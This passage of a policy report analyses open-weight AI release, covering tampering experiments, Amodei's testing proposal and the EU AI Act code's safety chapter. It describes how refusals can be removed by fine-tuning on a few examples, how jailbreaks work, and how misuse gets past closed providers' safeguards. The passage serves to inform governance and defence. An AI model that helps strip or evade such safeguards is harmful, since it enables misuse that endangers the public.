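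The claim about scrutiny is well founded. Nearly all the tampering experiments in earlier sections used open-weight models, because researchers needed the weights. But they learned a great deal from small or old models, so the benefit doesn't require publishing the most dangerous ones.

Open weights don't remove single points of failure either. Tse and colleagues warn that when many applications use the same few open base models, one flaw can affect all of them. Open weights do protect against an outage or a change of policy at a closed provider.

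The letter is also right that misuse gets past closed providers' safeguards, as it did in some of Anthropic's biology cases, and nobody knows how many other cases went unnoticed. If a hosted model's safeguards let through ten times as many attempts as its provider believes, the 54-fold gap calculated above shrinks to about fivefold. That gap would still be large, and the provider could tighten its safeguards once it discovered the problem.

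Amodei's claims about monitoring and recall are hard to dispute, but his proposal for testing leaves more questions unanswered. A fair test has to treat open and closed models differently, because testing an open model only as published would miss what it could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tests that include this fine-tuning are expensive, and Casper and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet run them efficiently across the thousands of models in circulation. Testing the worst case once, on the original model, would avoid much of that work, since it should anticipate most of what later versions could do.

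He also doesn't say in his reply what happens to a model that fails. If the developer is then barred from publishing the weights, the rule would in effect ban the open release of that model, but not open weights in general. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. If the rule applied only to American developers, attackers could still download the strongest Chinese models.

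### What European law requires

The European Union (EU) already has rules that take release mode into account. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. A voluntary code of practice gives providers a way to meet these duties, and the relevant part is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise safeguards that can withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaks, given how they plan to release the model. Refusals that can be removed by fine-tuning on ten examples might be adequate if users can only chat with the model, but inadequate if they can download its weights. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, initially withholding the weights, and monitoring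 inputs and outputs, which a developer can't do for copies that other people run.

Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for someone deactivating the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the chapter requires them to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Withdrawal and recall are little use once weights are published, so providers have to control the risk almost entirely through the decision they make before release. They must also report how the model's risks with safeguards in place compare with its risks at full capability. For deliberate misuse of open weights, the risks at full capability matter most.

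The chapter also contains some marginal reasoning. Duties to protect a model from theft end when the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model with capabilities inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. This makes sense if a thief would gain nothing new. But a model can be inferior overall and still better at one dangerous task, and the wording doesn't clearly cover that case.

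According to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the draft exempts some open-source models from its transparency section, but not the most advanced models, those with systemic risk.

Deciding which models to cover is harder. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The experts who led the drafting expected this to cover only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warn that hundreds of models may soon exceed the threshold. Gomes worries that small models that people can run and alter at home may fall below it. Both problems arise because training compute is only a rough guide to what an attacker can do with a model.

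The European Commission lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the code's signatories, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta are not on the list. The AI Act can still apply to them if they offer their models in the EU, but they haven't promised to meet the code's standard for resistance to fine-tuning attacks.
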